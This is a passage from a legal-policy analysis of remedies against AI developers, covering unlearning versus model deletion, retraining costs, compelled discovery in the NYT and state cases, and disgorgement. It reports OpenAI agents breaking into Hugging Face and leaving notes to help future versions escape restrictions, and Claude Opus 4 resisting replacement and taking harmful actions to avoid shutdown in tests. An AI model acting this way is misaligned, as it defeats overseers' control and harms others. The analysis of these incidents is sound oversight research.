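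With 20 shards, removing one record means retraining at most 5% of the system. But if the records are scattered at random, removing 20 would affect 64% of the shards on average, and removing 100 would affect more than 99%, so sharding would save almost no retraining. A developer that had put all the patient records in one shard could drop that shard, but a model trained only on patient records would contribute little to a general system. Smaller shards also make weaker models. Achille and colleagues report that an improved version of the method, tested on seven image classification tasks, cut the computation needed to forget data to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, though with more errors. The developer also has to choose this design before training, because it can't divide a finished model into shards to comply with a court order.

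Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer gathers examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep, then trains it to do badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. Approximate unlearning takes very little compute compared with retraining.

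An output filter, like the one that could hide the song lyrics in the Munich case, leaves the weights unchanged. It may be enough if the plaintiff objects to what users see, but it can't satisfy an order to remove data from the model. A filter also needs some record of what to block. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer may therefore have to keep private information to stop its model from revealing it.

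### How much comes back

Researchers test unlearning by training the altered model a little further and seeing whether the lost material returns. If it returns quickly, the unlearning mostly hid it. In 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method it tested on knowledge from the model's main training. More recent results are similar for the older methods:

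| Study | Model and method | Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After tampering or further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, seven of eight methods | Hazardous biology questions | 70% | 24–32% | 57–71% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, RMU | Hacking questions | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, RMU | Extraction of invented biographies (0 to 1) | Not given | 0.05 | 0.76 |
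| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, trained without the biographies | Same | Does not apply | 0.06 (no unlearning needed) | 0.08 |

The biology test has four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of tampering on each model, and the table shows the result of the most effective one. They found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. Only the eighth method held up against tampering, with its model scoring 36%, but that model struggled to write fluently.

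The last two rows matter most for a court. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a model completes an answer when given its start. Before further training, the unlearned model scored slightly lower than the model that had never seen the biographies, and an auditor who only asked it questions would have passed it. After both models received the same light training on a mixture of removed and retained material, the unlearned model scored far higher.

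This training may have put some of the biographies back. But Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller unlearned model using only biographies it was supposed to keep. Its score for the removed biographies rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while the score of a model trained without them stayed at 0.06, so the removed facts must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

Question-and-answer tests can mislead in other ways. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) examined 12 methods and found that models that seemed to forget equally well had often changed very differently inside. On Llama 3.1 8B, by their main measure, three of the methods had changed almost nothing. Another method, RMU, changed how the model handled harmless biology and computer security nearly as much as how it handled the dangerous parts of those subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*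 (2026) adds that standard tests can miss severe damage to harmless knowledge close to the removed material, because they check the model on distant subjects. A hospital's model could therefore become unreliable about ordinary infections after a court ordered the developer to remove other knowledge from it.

Newer methods resist relearning better. Throughout a limited round of relearning, the best version in *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness of older methods to changing the most prominent patterns in a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Its alternative targets less prominent patterns and substantially reduces recovery. Chen and colleagues removed selected weights, which held the score on the table's biography test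 to 0.15 instead of 0.76. However, the model scored 0.50 for general usefulness, against 0.66 for the model trained without the biographies.

Keeping material out of training data generally works better than removing it from the model later, although the size of the advantage depends on the test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data without hazardous biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that material, but they could still use hazardous information in the prompt. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology to a set of weights that they could switch off after training. Restoring the model's grasp of biology then took 92 million tokens, about the same as for a model trained on filtered data and seven times as many as for one treated with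 RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that filtering was much easier to undo. Its filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding RMU afterwards raised this to 0.15 million. Actively suppressing medical knowledge during training raised it to 2.09 million, which is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The results may differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues partly because a model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than hazardous biology, so a filter leaves more of it behind.

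All these models are far smaller than the ones at the center of most lawsuits, but the results still suggest how a court should test a claim of unlearning. The court could have a trusted laboratory give the same further training to the altered model and to a comparison model that never saw the data, then check whether the two diverge. The comparison model could be a small one if a full-size one would cost too much.

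Knowledge that remains in the weights after unlearning matters less for a hosted model, because the developer controls who can train it further. If a plaintiff only wants the chatbot to stop revealing her records, unlearning plus a filter might be enough. For an open-weight model, or one likely to be stolen, a judge should assume that anyone with modest skill can recover the material.

### What retraining would cost

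According to Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026, the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. The research group Epoch AI, whose data the chart uses, projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing as they had.

Suppose the developer with the patient records spent $500 million on its final training run. Suppose also that it needs one month to clean the data, three months to train and two months for safety training and testing. Its options would look something like this:

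| Option | Computing cost | Time | Is the data's influence gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | $500 million | 6 months | Yes, if the developer finds every copy |
| Retraining one of 20 separate parts | $25 million | 3 to 4 months | Yes, but only if it planned for this |
| Approximate unlearning (assumed to cost 1% of training) | $5 million | 2 to 3 months, mostly testing | Unproven |
| Output filter | Under $1 million | Weeks | No |

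Cleaning the data would add little to the cost. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and that share would cost under $5 million here. Losing the flagship product for six months would probably cost the developer more than the computing.

A deletion order destroys the model's weights, but the developer keeps the code and its staff still know which designs worked. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of developers' spending on research computing goes to work other than the final training run, such as experiments and runs that never become products. If the final run cost $500 million, the developer probably spent more than another $500 million working out how to do it. Staff can also use whatever they have learned since, so the replacement may well be more capable than the model the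 court destroyed.

### What deletion does to safety

If no copies survive, deletion takes a dangerous capability away from one developer, in this example for about six months. The loss is unlikely to last longer unless the capability came from the unlawful data, because a replacement trained without the patient records could still hack. Even when the data is connected to the danger, removing it often does not remove the danger. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course.

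Even incomplete deletion reduces the risk of theft. Suppose ten sites hold copies of the weights and each copy has a 1% chance per year of being stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6% a year. Deleting nine of the copies reduces that chance to 1%. An order to delete old backups and checkpoints could therefore make the public safer without affecting the model in use.

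Deleting a model's weights destroys evidence. When a model misbehaves, logs show what it did, but investigators need the weights to find out why. With the weights, they can rerun the incident, change one condition at a time, look at the model's internal activity and check whether a proposed fix works. Retraining on the same data would not reproduce the model, because training is partly random. If a court had ordered OpenAI to delete its latest models in September 2026, the order would have ended much of the investigation into their escapes and break-ins.

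The developer also loses safety work. It keeps the examples it used to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it has to repeat the training, and its old test results describe a model that no longer exists. Achille and colleagues note that even slight changes to the training process can alter a model's behavior enough to disrupt the systems that depend on it. The new model might answer a dangerous prompt that the old one refused.

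A broadly worded order could even require a developer to delete safeguards. Developers often train the classifiers that detect misuse on a model's own conversations. If an order covers everything that "originated" from the data, the developer may have to delete those classifiers, although they could have protected the replacement model.

A short deadline adds to the problem. Everalbum's 90 days were ample for a small company with a face recognition product, but in the example above, the new training run would not finish within 90 days. A developer with no product to sell would be tempted to shorten the two months of safety training and testing, the only stage it could cut without making the model look worse to customers. A judge could reduce the temptation by letting the developer keep selling the old model until the new one passes the same safety tests, but the unlawful use would then continue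 for months.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

A deletion order could also conflict with a public promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model and records its answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

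Anthropic gives four reasons for its promise to preserve retired models. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and some users value particular models. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the scenario left it no other options, it took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if it doesn't destroy them. Whether the promise changes how models behave is unclear, but permanent deletion under a court order would remove whatever reassurance it provides.

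Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights makes no exception for court orders, but it doesn't need one, because a company's own promise doesn't excuse it from obeying a court. Anthropic could still present its reasons for the commitment before the judge decides. The research value of old weights is a good argument for storing them under seal instead of destroying them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, also points out that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it closes.

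Keeping every model forever also creates a security risk, because any stored weights could be stolen. An old model with weak safeguards could still be useful to a criminal, though less so as better open-weight models appear.

### When deletion would lower risk

Deletion makes the most sense for a specialized model whose danger comes from data that is hard to get. Suppose a company steals a laboratory's unpublished records of experiments on dangerous viruses and fine-tunes a model on them. It keeps the model on its own servers, and no public model can do the same things. After investigators collect the evidence they need, a court could order the company to delete the fine-tuned weights, the checkpoints and the stolen records. The company could keep the general model it started from, which was not trained on the records.

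In that case, deleting the records themselves would matter most. Anyone who had them could fine-tune another model within days, while a company without them would have to repeat years of laboratory work. Deletion would achieve much less for a general-purpose model trained on public text, because the data is easy to collect again, the developer knows how to use it, and several competitors probably have similar models already. Deleting such a model would make sense on safety grounds mainly if the weights were likely to be stolen and could not be secured, and the court had also restricted the developer from training a replacement.

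## Compelled disclosure, evidence preservation and data sharing

A developer usually has to hand over information long before a court considers ordering it to delete its model. Most of this disclosure happens before any judge has found that the developer broke the law, so it is not strictly a remedy. It still affects safety, because it may reveal a danger the developer kept quiet or give thieves information they can use.

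### How information leaves a developer

| Route | Who receives the information | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena before a lawsuit | Government investigators | Confidentiality rules in the statute, or terms agreed with the agency |
| Discovery | The other side's lawyers and experts | Protective order |
| Inspection in a secure room | A few named lawyers and experts | No copying, no internet connection |
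| Court filing | The judge and, by default, the public | Sealing or redaction |
| Data sharing ordered after judgment | Rivals, usually | Conditions in the judgment |

During a lawsuit, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand anything relevant to a claim or defense, unless it is privileged (legal advice, for example) or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to the needs of the case. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic records, wording broad enough to cover a model.

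The developer can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. The order's strictest tier usually excludes the opposing company's own staff, because a rival's engineer can't forget a useful training method after reading about it.

Source code and training data often get even more protection. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for a group of authors examine its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Reviewers had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones outside. The same arrangement would suit a model, because an expert could send it thousands of test prompts without the weights ever leaving the developer's machines.

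The drawback is that the developer controls the equipment. In November 2024 The New York Times complained that OpenAI had erased the results of its lawyers' searches from one of the review machines. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a setup change that the Times had requested and says the Times only needed to rerun its searches. A neutral host would avoid such disputes but would also create another place from which the data could be stolen.

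Protective orders offer much less confidentiality once a party attaches evidence to a court filing. The public has a presumptive right to read what judges rely on, and a company must justify sealing a document. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes internal messages that became public this way in September 2026. In one, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat," a disclosure that was embarrassing for OpenAI but of no use to an attacker.

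### The chat logs in the Times case

In May 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The Times and other publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) states that the preservation order covered free and paid consumer accounts and many outside programmers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI put the saved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order, according to Law360.

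OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* reports that the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. Lightcap describes these as limited data from April to September 2025 that excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

For a copyright case, the order to preserve logs placed a heavy burden on people outside the dispute, and it created a large store of private material for hackers to target. A similar order could be far more useful in a case about suicides or cyberattacks, where the logs may be the only record of the model's answers. The judge could limit that order to conversations that the developer's safety systems had flagged.

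The next dispute was about who could read the logs. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The dispute later narrowed to 20 million, drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that might contain Times articles, but the Times refused.

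In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk despite the protective order. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it has complied.

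Whether the Times needed 20 million chats depends on how rare the relevant ones are. If one chat in 1,000 reproduced a news article, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 14%. If the rate were one in 100,000, the smaller sample would contain about two examples, and finding 200 would take the full 20 million. Nobody knew the rate in advance, so Wang could have ordered a small sample first and enlarged it if necessary. OpenAI's own proposal had a different weakness, because the Times would have had to trust OpenAI's search.

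OpenAI removed names, passwords and other identifying details before producing the chats, and it used access controls to stop the Times from copying irrelevant ones. Only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to see them. These measures reduce the risk to privacy but don't eliminate it, so a Times spokesperson overstated the case in telling Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that no user's privacy was at risk. If 10% of the 20 million chats contained identifying details and the scrubbing worked on 99.9% of those, about 2,000 chats would still be identifiable, though the protective order makes it unlikely that anyone will misuse them.

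In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which ChatGPT had generated before OpenAI added a filter to stop it from reciting protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and postponed deciding whether to penalize the company.

The publishers asked again in July, when their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence," according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. If that is right, the Times had good reason to reject a search run by OpenAI. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can let the jury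 assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, or even enter judgment against that party, but only if the party meant to keep the other side from using them. It is unclear whether Wang has ruled on the request. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on November 2, both sides were still waiting to learn whether the court would decide fair use without a trial.

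The dispute may also change how OpenAI monitors its models. While fighting the order for the 20 million chats, it said it was speeding up its security plans, which include encryption that would stop even OpenAI from reading users' messages. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse and could pass the worst cases to human reviewers. Users would gain privacy, and plaintiffs would have less to demand. But investigators often recognize a new kind of misuse only when they reread old conversations, which they could not do if the chats were encrypted this way.

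### What the states demanded from OpenAI

State attorneys general can subpoena documents without filing a lawsuit. On June 12, 2026, a coalition led by New York's Letitia James served OpenAI with a subpoena. The coalition included 42 attorneys general, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. The coalition wanted documents on advertising, techniques for keeping users engaged, health data, minors and older people, and the tendency of models to flatter users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Neither side appears to have published what OpenAI handed over.

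The second group of demands came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman, demanding that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These include records of earlier intrusions, internal reviews, complaints about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's restrictions. The states warned that OpenAI could face penalties in any later lawsuit if it failed to preserve evidence.

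The states also told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. A letter can't compel OpenAI to do either. The demand to stop testing was also risky, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability may release it without knowing what it can do. The states reduced this risk by letting the tests resume once OpenAI could contain them.

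Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on August 20 under its consumer protection law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including requests for all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, a description of the safety measures in place, and material on any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers, which would give OpenAI an argument for narrowing them.

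OpenAI had until September 14 to answer the Alabama attorney general's subpoena. It had already promised to give a technical report to "relevant government authorities" and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The report came out on August 26. According to Sabin's account of it in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert about three weeks before the incident peaked, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have rewarded some of the behavior that led to the break-in. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

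This information is useful to every developer that runs similar tests. But OpenAI chose what went into the report, and it is unclear what else it gave Alabama. Other investigators evidently wanted more than the public version. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general announced a subpoena on October 1. By early November, Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, had sent one too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

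### Google's search data

In all these cases, recipients are supposed to use the information only for the dispute. In *United States v. Google*, however, the court ordered Google to share data so that its rivals could use it to build better products.

Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. These payments brought Google more users, whose searches and clicks helped it improve its results. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of the data it had gained with qualified competitors. They can get a one-time snapshot of parts of Google's search index, such as web addresses and the dates when Google last visited them, along with some data about what users searched for and clicked on. Google does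 not have to share its algorithms or its advertising data.

AI companies can qualify, and some are eager to. Turley testified for the government in 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results and Google had refused.

To receive Google's search data, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, show a real plan to compete, and pose no risk to US national security. A technical committee advises on the standards. Google must also protect users' privacy before it shares their data. These conditions are sensible for search data, where the main risk is to people's privacy. They would be too weak for an order to share a frontier model's weights, which could be used in attacks and couldn't be recalled if one careless recipient leaked them. To help a leading developer's rivals, a court could instead order the developer to sell them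 access to its hosted model on fair terms, with the safeguards still running.

The Justice Department had originally wanted more, proposing in November 2024 that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Google had invested about $3 billion. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and asked only for advance notice of future investments. It said evidence from AI companies had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space."

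Its concern was competition, but the same reasoning applies to safety. A developer that suddenly loses a major investor may cut teams that earn no revenue, or accept money from an investor who cares less about safeguards.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department filed its own appeal the following month. Google's request made sense whatever the merits of its appeal, because a company can sign contracts again if an appeals court overturns a ban on them, but it cannot undo its rivals' use of data they have already received.

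### How evidence leaks, and what would do the most damage

Courts do not protect confidential documents very well. In August 2025 the federal judiciary acknowledged that sophisticated attackers had targeted its electronic filing system, which holds both sealed and public documents. Politico reported that the breach may have exposed the identities of confidential informants, and The New York Times later reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Courts had begun accepting their most sensitive documents on paper or on secure devices after an earlier breach in 2021, and some extended this practice to more sealed filings in 2025.

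Lawyers and companies can also disclose confidential information by accident. In Apple's patent case against Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm failed to black out the terms of Apple's license agreements in an expert report, which reached dozens of Samsung employees. A judge ordered the firm to pay about $2 million in costs. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally revealed its unreleased Xbox plans in files it uploaded for a federal court.

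No model weights appear to have leaked through a lawsuit so far. But these cases suggest that a judge should assume that anything a party files, even under seal, could reach a capable foreign intelligence service. Safety evidence varies greatly in how much that would matter:

| Information, most dangerous first | What a thief could do with it | How long the danger lasts | What a court usually needs instead |
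|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and remove its refusals | Years | Supervised tests on the developer's machines |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities and working jailbreaks | Attack software, or misuse the hosted model | Until the fix is in place | A summary, with details for one or two experts |
| Safety test results | Copy any dangerous answers, or train a model to pass the test | Varies | Scores and methods, without the dangerous answers |
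| Incident reports | Little, unless they include passwords or attack code | Usually short | A timeline, the causes and who decided what |

Vulnerability findings could rank above the weights for a few days if they concern software that hospitals or power companies run. They rank lower overall because their value falls once people install the fix. Developers can often block the technique behind a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, but nobody can patch weights after they are stolen.

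Disclosing test results and incident reports offers the most public benefit relative to the risk. A judge, a regulator or another developer can learn a lot from knowing that a model escaped in three of 50 trials, while a criminal gains almost nothing. Raw logs are riskier to disclose, because the log of a successful break-in may serve as instructions for repeating it.

A demand can be worded without regard to these differences. Alabama asked OpenAI for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Read literally, that includes the weights. The state also asked OpenAI to identify every credential involved, and to send its electronic files on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive. Alabama surely didn't expect to receive the weights of a frontier model with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI would have objected. But the request could easily have excluded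 weights and live credentials, which would be much easier to steal from a state prosecutor's office than from OpenAI.

### Whether discovery stops firms from writing down risks

A memo warning that a model might escape its test environment can help a company prevent an accident, but if one happens, the memo becomes very damaging evidence against the company. Companies therefore argue that broad discovery makes engineers less willing to write such memos.

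Good evidence shows that fear of litigation changes what people write. After General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 over a faulty ignition switch, US regulators published a 2008 presentation in which the company told staff to avoid 69 words and phrases, including "defect" and "deathtrap." An internal investigation led by the lawyer Anton Valukas found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to.

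Google did something similar with competition law, telling employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and letting many internal chats disappear after 24 hours. Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, though he did not penalize the company for this.

The closest research concerns cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with data breaches. They found that, to preserve legal privilege, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could see the findings, and refused to share written reports with insurers or regulators. A company can lose that privilege by using a report for ordinary business purposes. Interviews can't show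 how many later attacks these practices caused, but a company that doesn't receive recommendations is less likely to fix its security weaknesses.

But a company that keeps no record of a hazard may not fix it. Suppose a memo warning of a fault would add $50 million to the damages in a lawsuit that has a 2% chance of happening. The memo's expected legal cost is $1 million. If it also raises the chance of fixing a fault that would cost $200 million by one percentage point, it saves an expected $2 million and is worth writing. Liability is part of the reason the fault is so expensive, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company reasons both to write the memo and to avoid writing it. An individual engineer may still keep quiet, because writing the memo could lead to years of depositions, while someone who says nothing is hard to identify.

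Alabama's eighth request could make this worse. It asks OpenAI to name everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, with contact details. Investigators may just want to find witnesses, and Alabama had joined the letter telling OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. But OpenAI's lawyers would have to compile the list, so the company would have a complete record of its internal critics. Someone with a minor worry might prefer to mention it informally so that it isn't recorded. Alabama could have asked for the concerns with the names removed, and then for the names of the few people it wanted to interview.

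### What aviation and hospitals keep out of court

Other industries have tried to solve this problem with legal protections. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, so a court can't rely on the board's conclusions about probable cause to decide who pays. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual findings and question witnesses for themselves.

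Pilots can also report near misses confidentially. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but no system existed to warn other airlines. NASA has collected these reports since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use them to punish pilots, except for accidents and crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

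In 2001, Denmark made reports from air traffic controllers confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, but investigators probably could not have learned much from 15 reports a year.

The results for hospitals are less encouraging. Nearly every US state protects some internal reviews of medical care from discovery, and a 2005 federal law added a privilege for analysis that hospitals send to outside patient safety organizations. Plaintiffs can still obtain the original medical records. Despite these protections, government inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had missed about 86% of the harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients. For most of the missed events, staff had not realized they were supposed to report them. A privilege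 does not help staff recognize which events to report, and an AI developer whose staff see thousands of odd model behaviors a week probably has the same problem.

Openness also seems to lead to fewer lawsuits than hospitals feared. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

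Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes its product safer after an injury, the plaintiff can't use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. OpenAI can therefore add parental controls after a teenager's death without giving the family evidence that the old version was defective. The family can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI denies it.

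The rule has large gaps. It restricts what a jury hears but doesn't limit what a company must produce in discovery. Several federal appeals courts have held that it covers the repair a company makes after an accident but not the company's analysis of the accident. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, whose version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, where a plaintiff must show a defect but not carelessness. The state's supreme court reasoned in 1974 that a mass manufacturer would not risk more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to avoid creating evidence in one case. This reasoning seems plausible for the maker of a chatbot with a billion users.

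### Safety facts that lawsuits brought out

The GM ignition case is also the best argument for discovery. Regulators had twice considered formally investigating related airbag failures and decided against it. Then the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a 2010 crash, sued GM. Their lawyer's expert took apart several switches and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The engineer in charge of the switch had denied under oath knowing of any such change. GM later recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

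Lawsuits have started to produce similar evidence about AI. In January 2026 a New Mexico court made public internal Meta documents in which safety staff objected to AI companions that could have sexual conversations with minors. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected stronger restrictions. Meta says the state picked the documents selectively. Without the suit, parents would probably not have known about the staff's objections.

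Such facts also come out without lawsuits. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August took most of their evidence from news reports, Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's public statements. Reporters had learned about the agent's escape notes from sources, not court files.

Protective orders and confidential settlements can also hide a danger that discovery has uncovered. Since 1990, Florida law has barred courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, which could matter in the state's suit against OpenAI. The law makes sense for a defective car, because drivers can stop using it, but immediately publishing an unfixed software vulnerability would help attackers first. In that case, a judge would do better to order the developer to warn those affected, fix the flaw by a set date and then disclose it publicly.

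A new privilege for AI safety reports could follow the aviation model and protect analysis but not facts. Engineers could then speculate freely about why a model misbehaved, while logs, test scores and records of changes to the model stayed open to discovery. The changed ignition switch was a fact of this kind, and a privilege for GM's internal reviews would not have kept Melton's lawyer from finding it.

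## Disgorgement, damages and penalties

Most lawsuits that uncover damaging facts end in a payment. The developer can keep running the model after paying, so the payment's effect on safety depends on whether developers expect to pay more than they gain by taking a risk, and on what spending they cut to make the payment.

### What sets the amount

| Payment | What the court measures | Main legal limit | Who usually receives it |
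|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The plaintiff's loss | The loss the plaintiff can prove | The plaintiff |
| Statutory damages | A range in a statute, such as $200 to $150,000 per copyrighted work | The top of the range | The plaintiff |
| Punitive damages | How badly the defendant behaved | Usually less than ten times the compensatory damages | The plaintiff, though some states take a share |
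| Disgorgement | The defendant's gain | Net profit from the violation | Victims |
| Civil penalties | The number of violations | A maximum per violation, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines | The government |

The modern limits on disgorgement come from *Liu v. SEC* (2020). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, had sued a couple who raised money for a cancer treatment center through a fraudulent investment fund. Lower courts ordered them to give up nearly everything investors had paid in. The Supreme Court allowed disgorgement but required judges to deduct legitimate expenses, as Mann explains in *Justices accept, but cabin, SEC's right to disgorgement in securities litigation*. The money should also generally go to victims, and each defendant should normally pay back only their own gains.

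The US Supreme Court ruled on disgorgement again on June 4, 2026, in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The SEC wanted more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. He argued that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money. The justices unanimously held that it didn't have to, because disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain.

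The ruling could help people who sue AI developers over privacy, since someone whose photos or medical records end up in a training set often loses no money. It interprets securities statutes, but it draws on general principles of equity that other courts can apply. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the ruling leaves open whether the SEC may keep the money instead of passing it to victims. The ruling also leaves open whether disgorgement is available for technical violations that harm nobody's protected interests.

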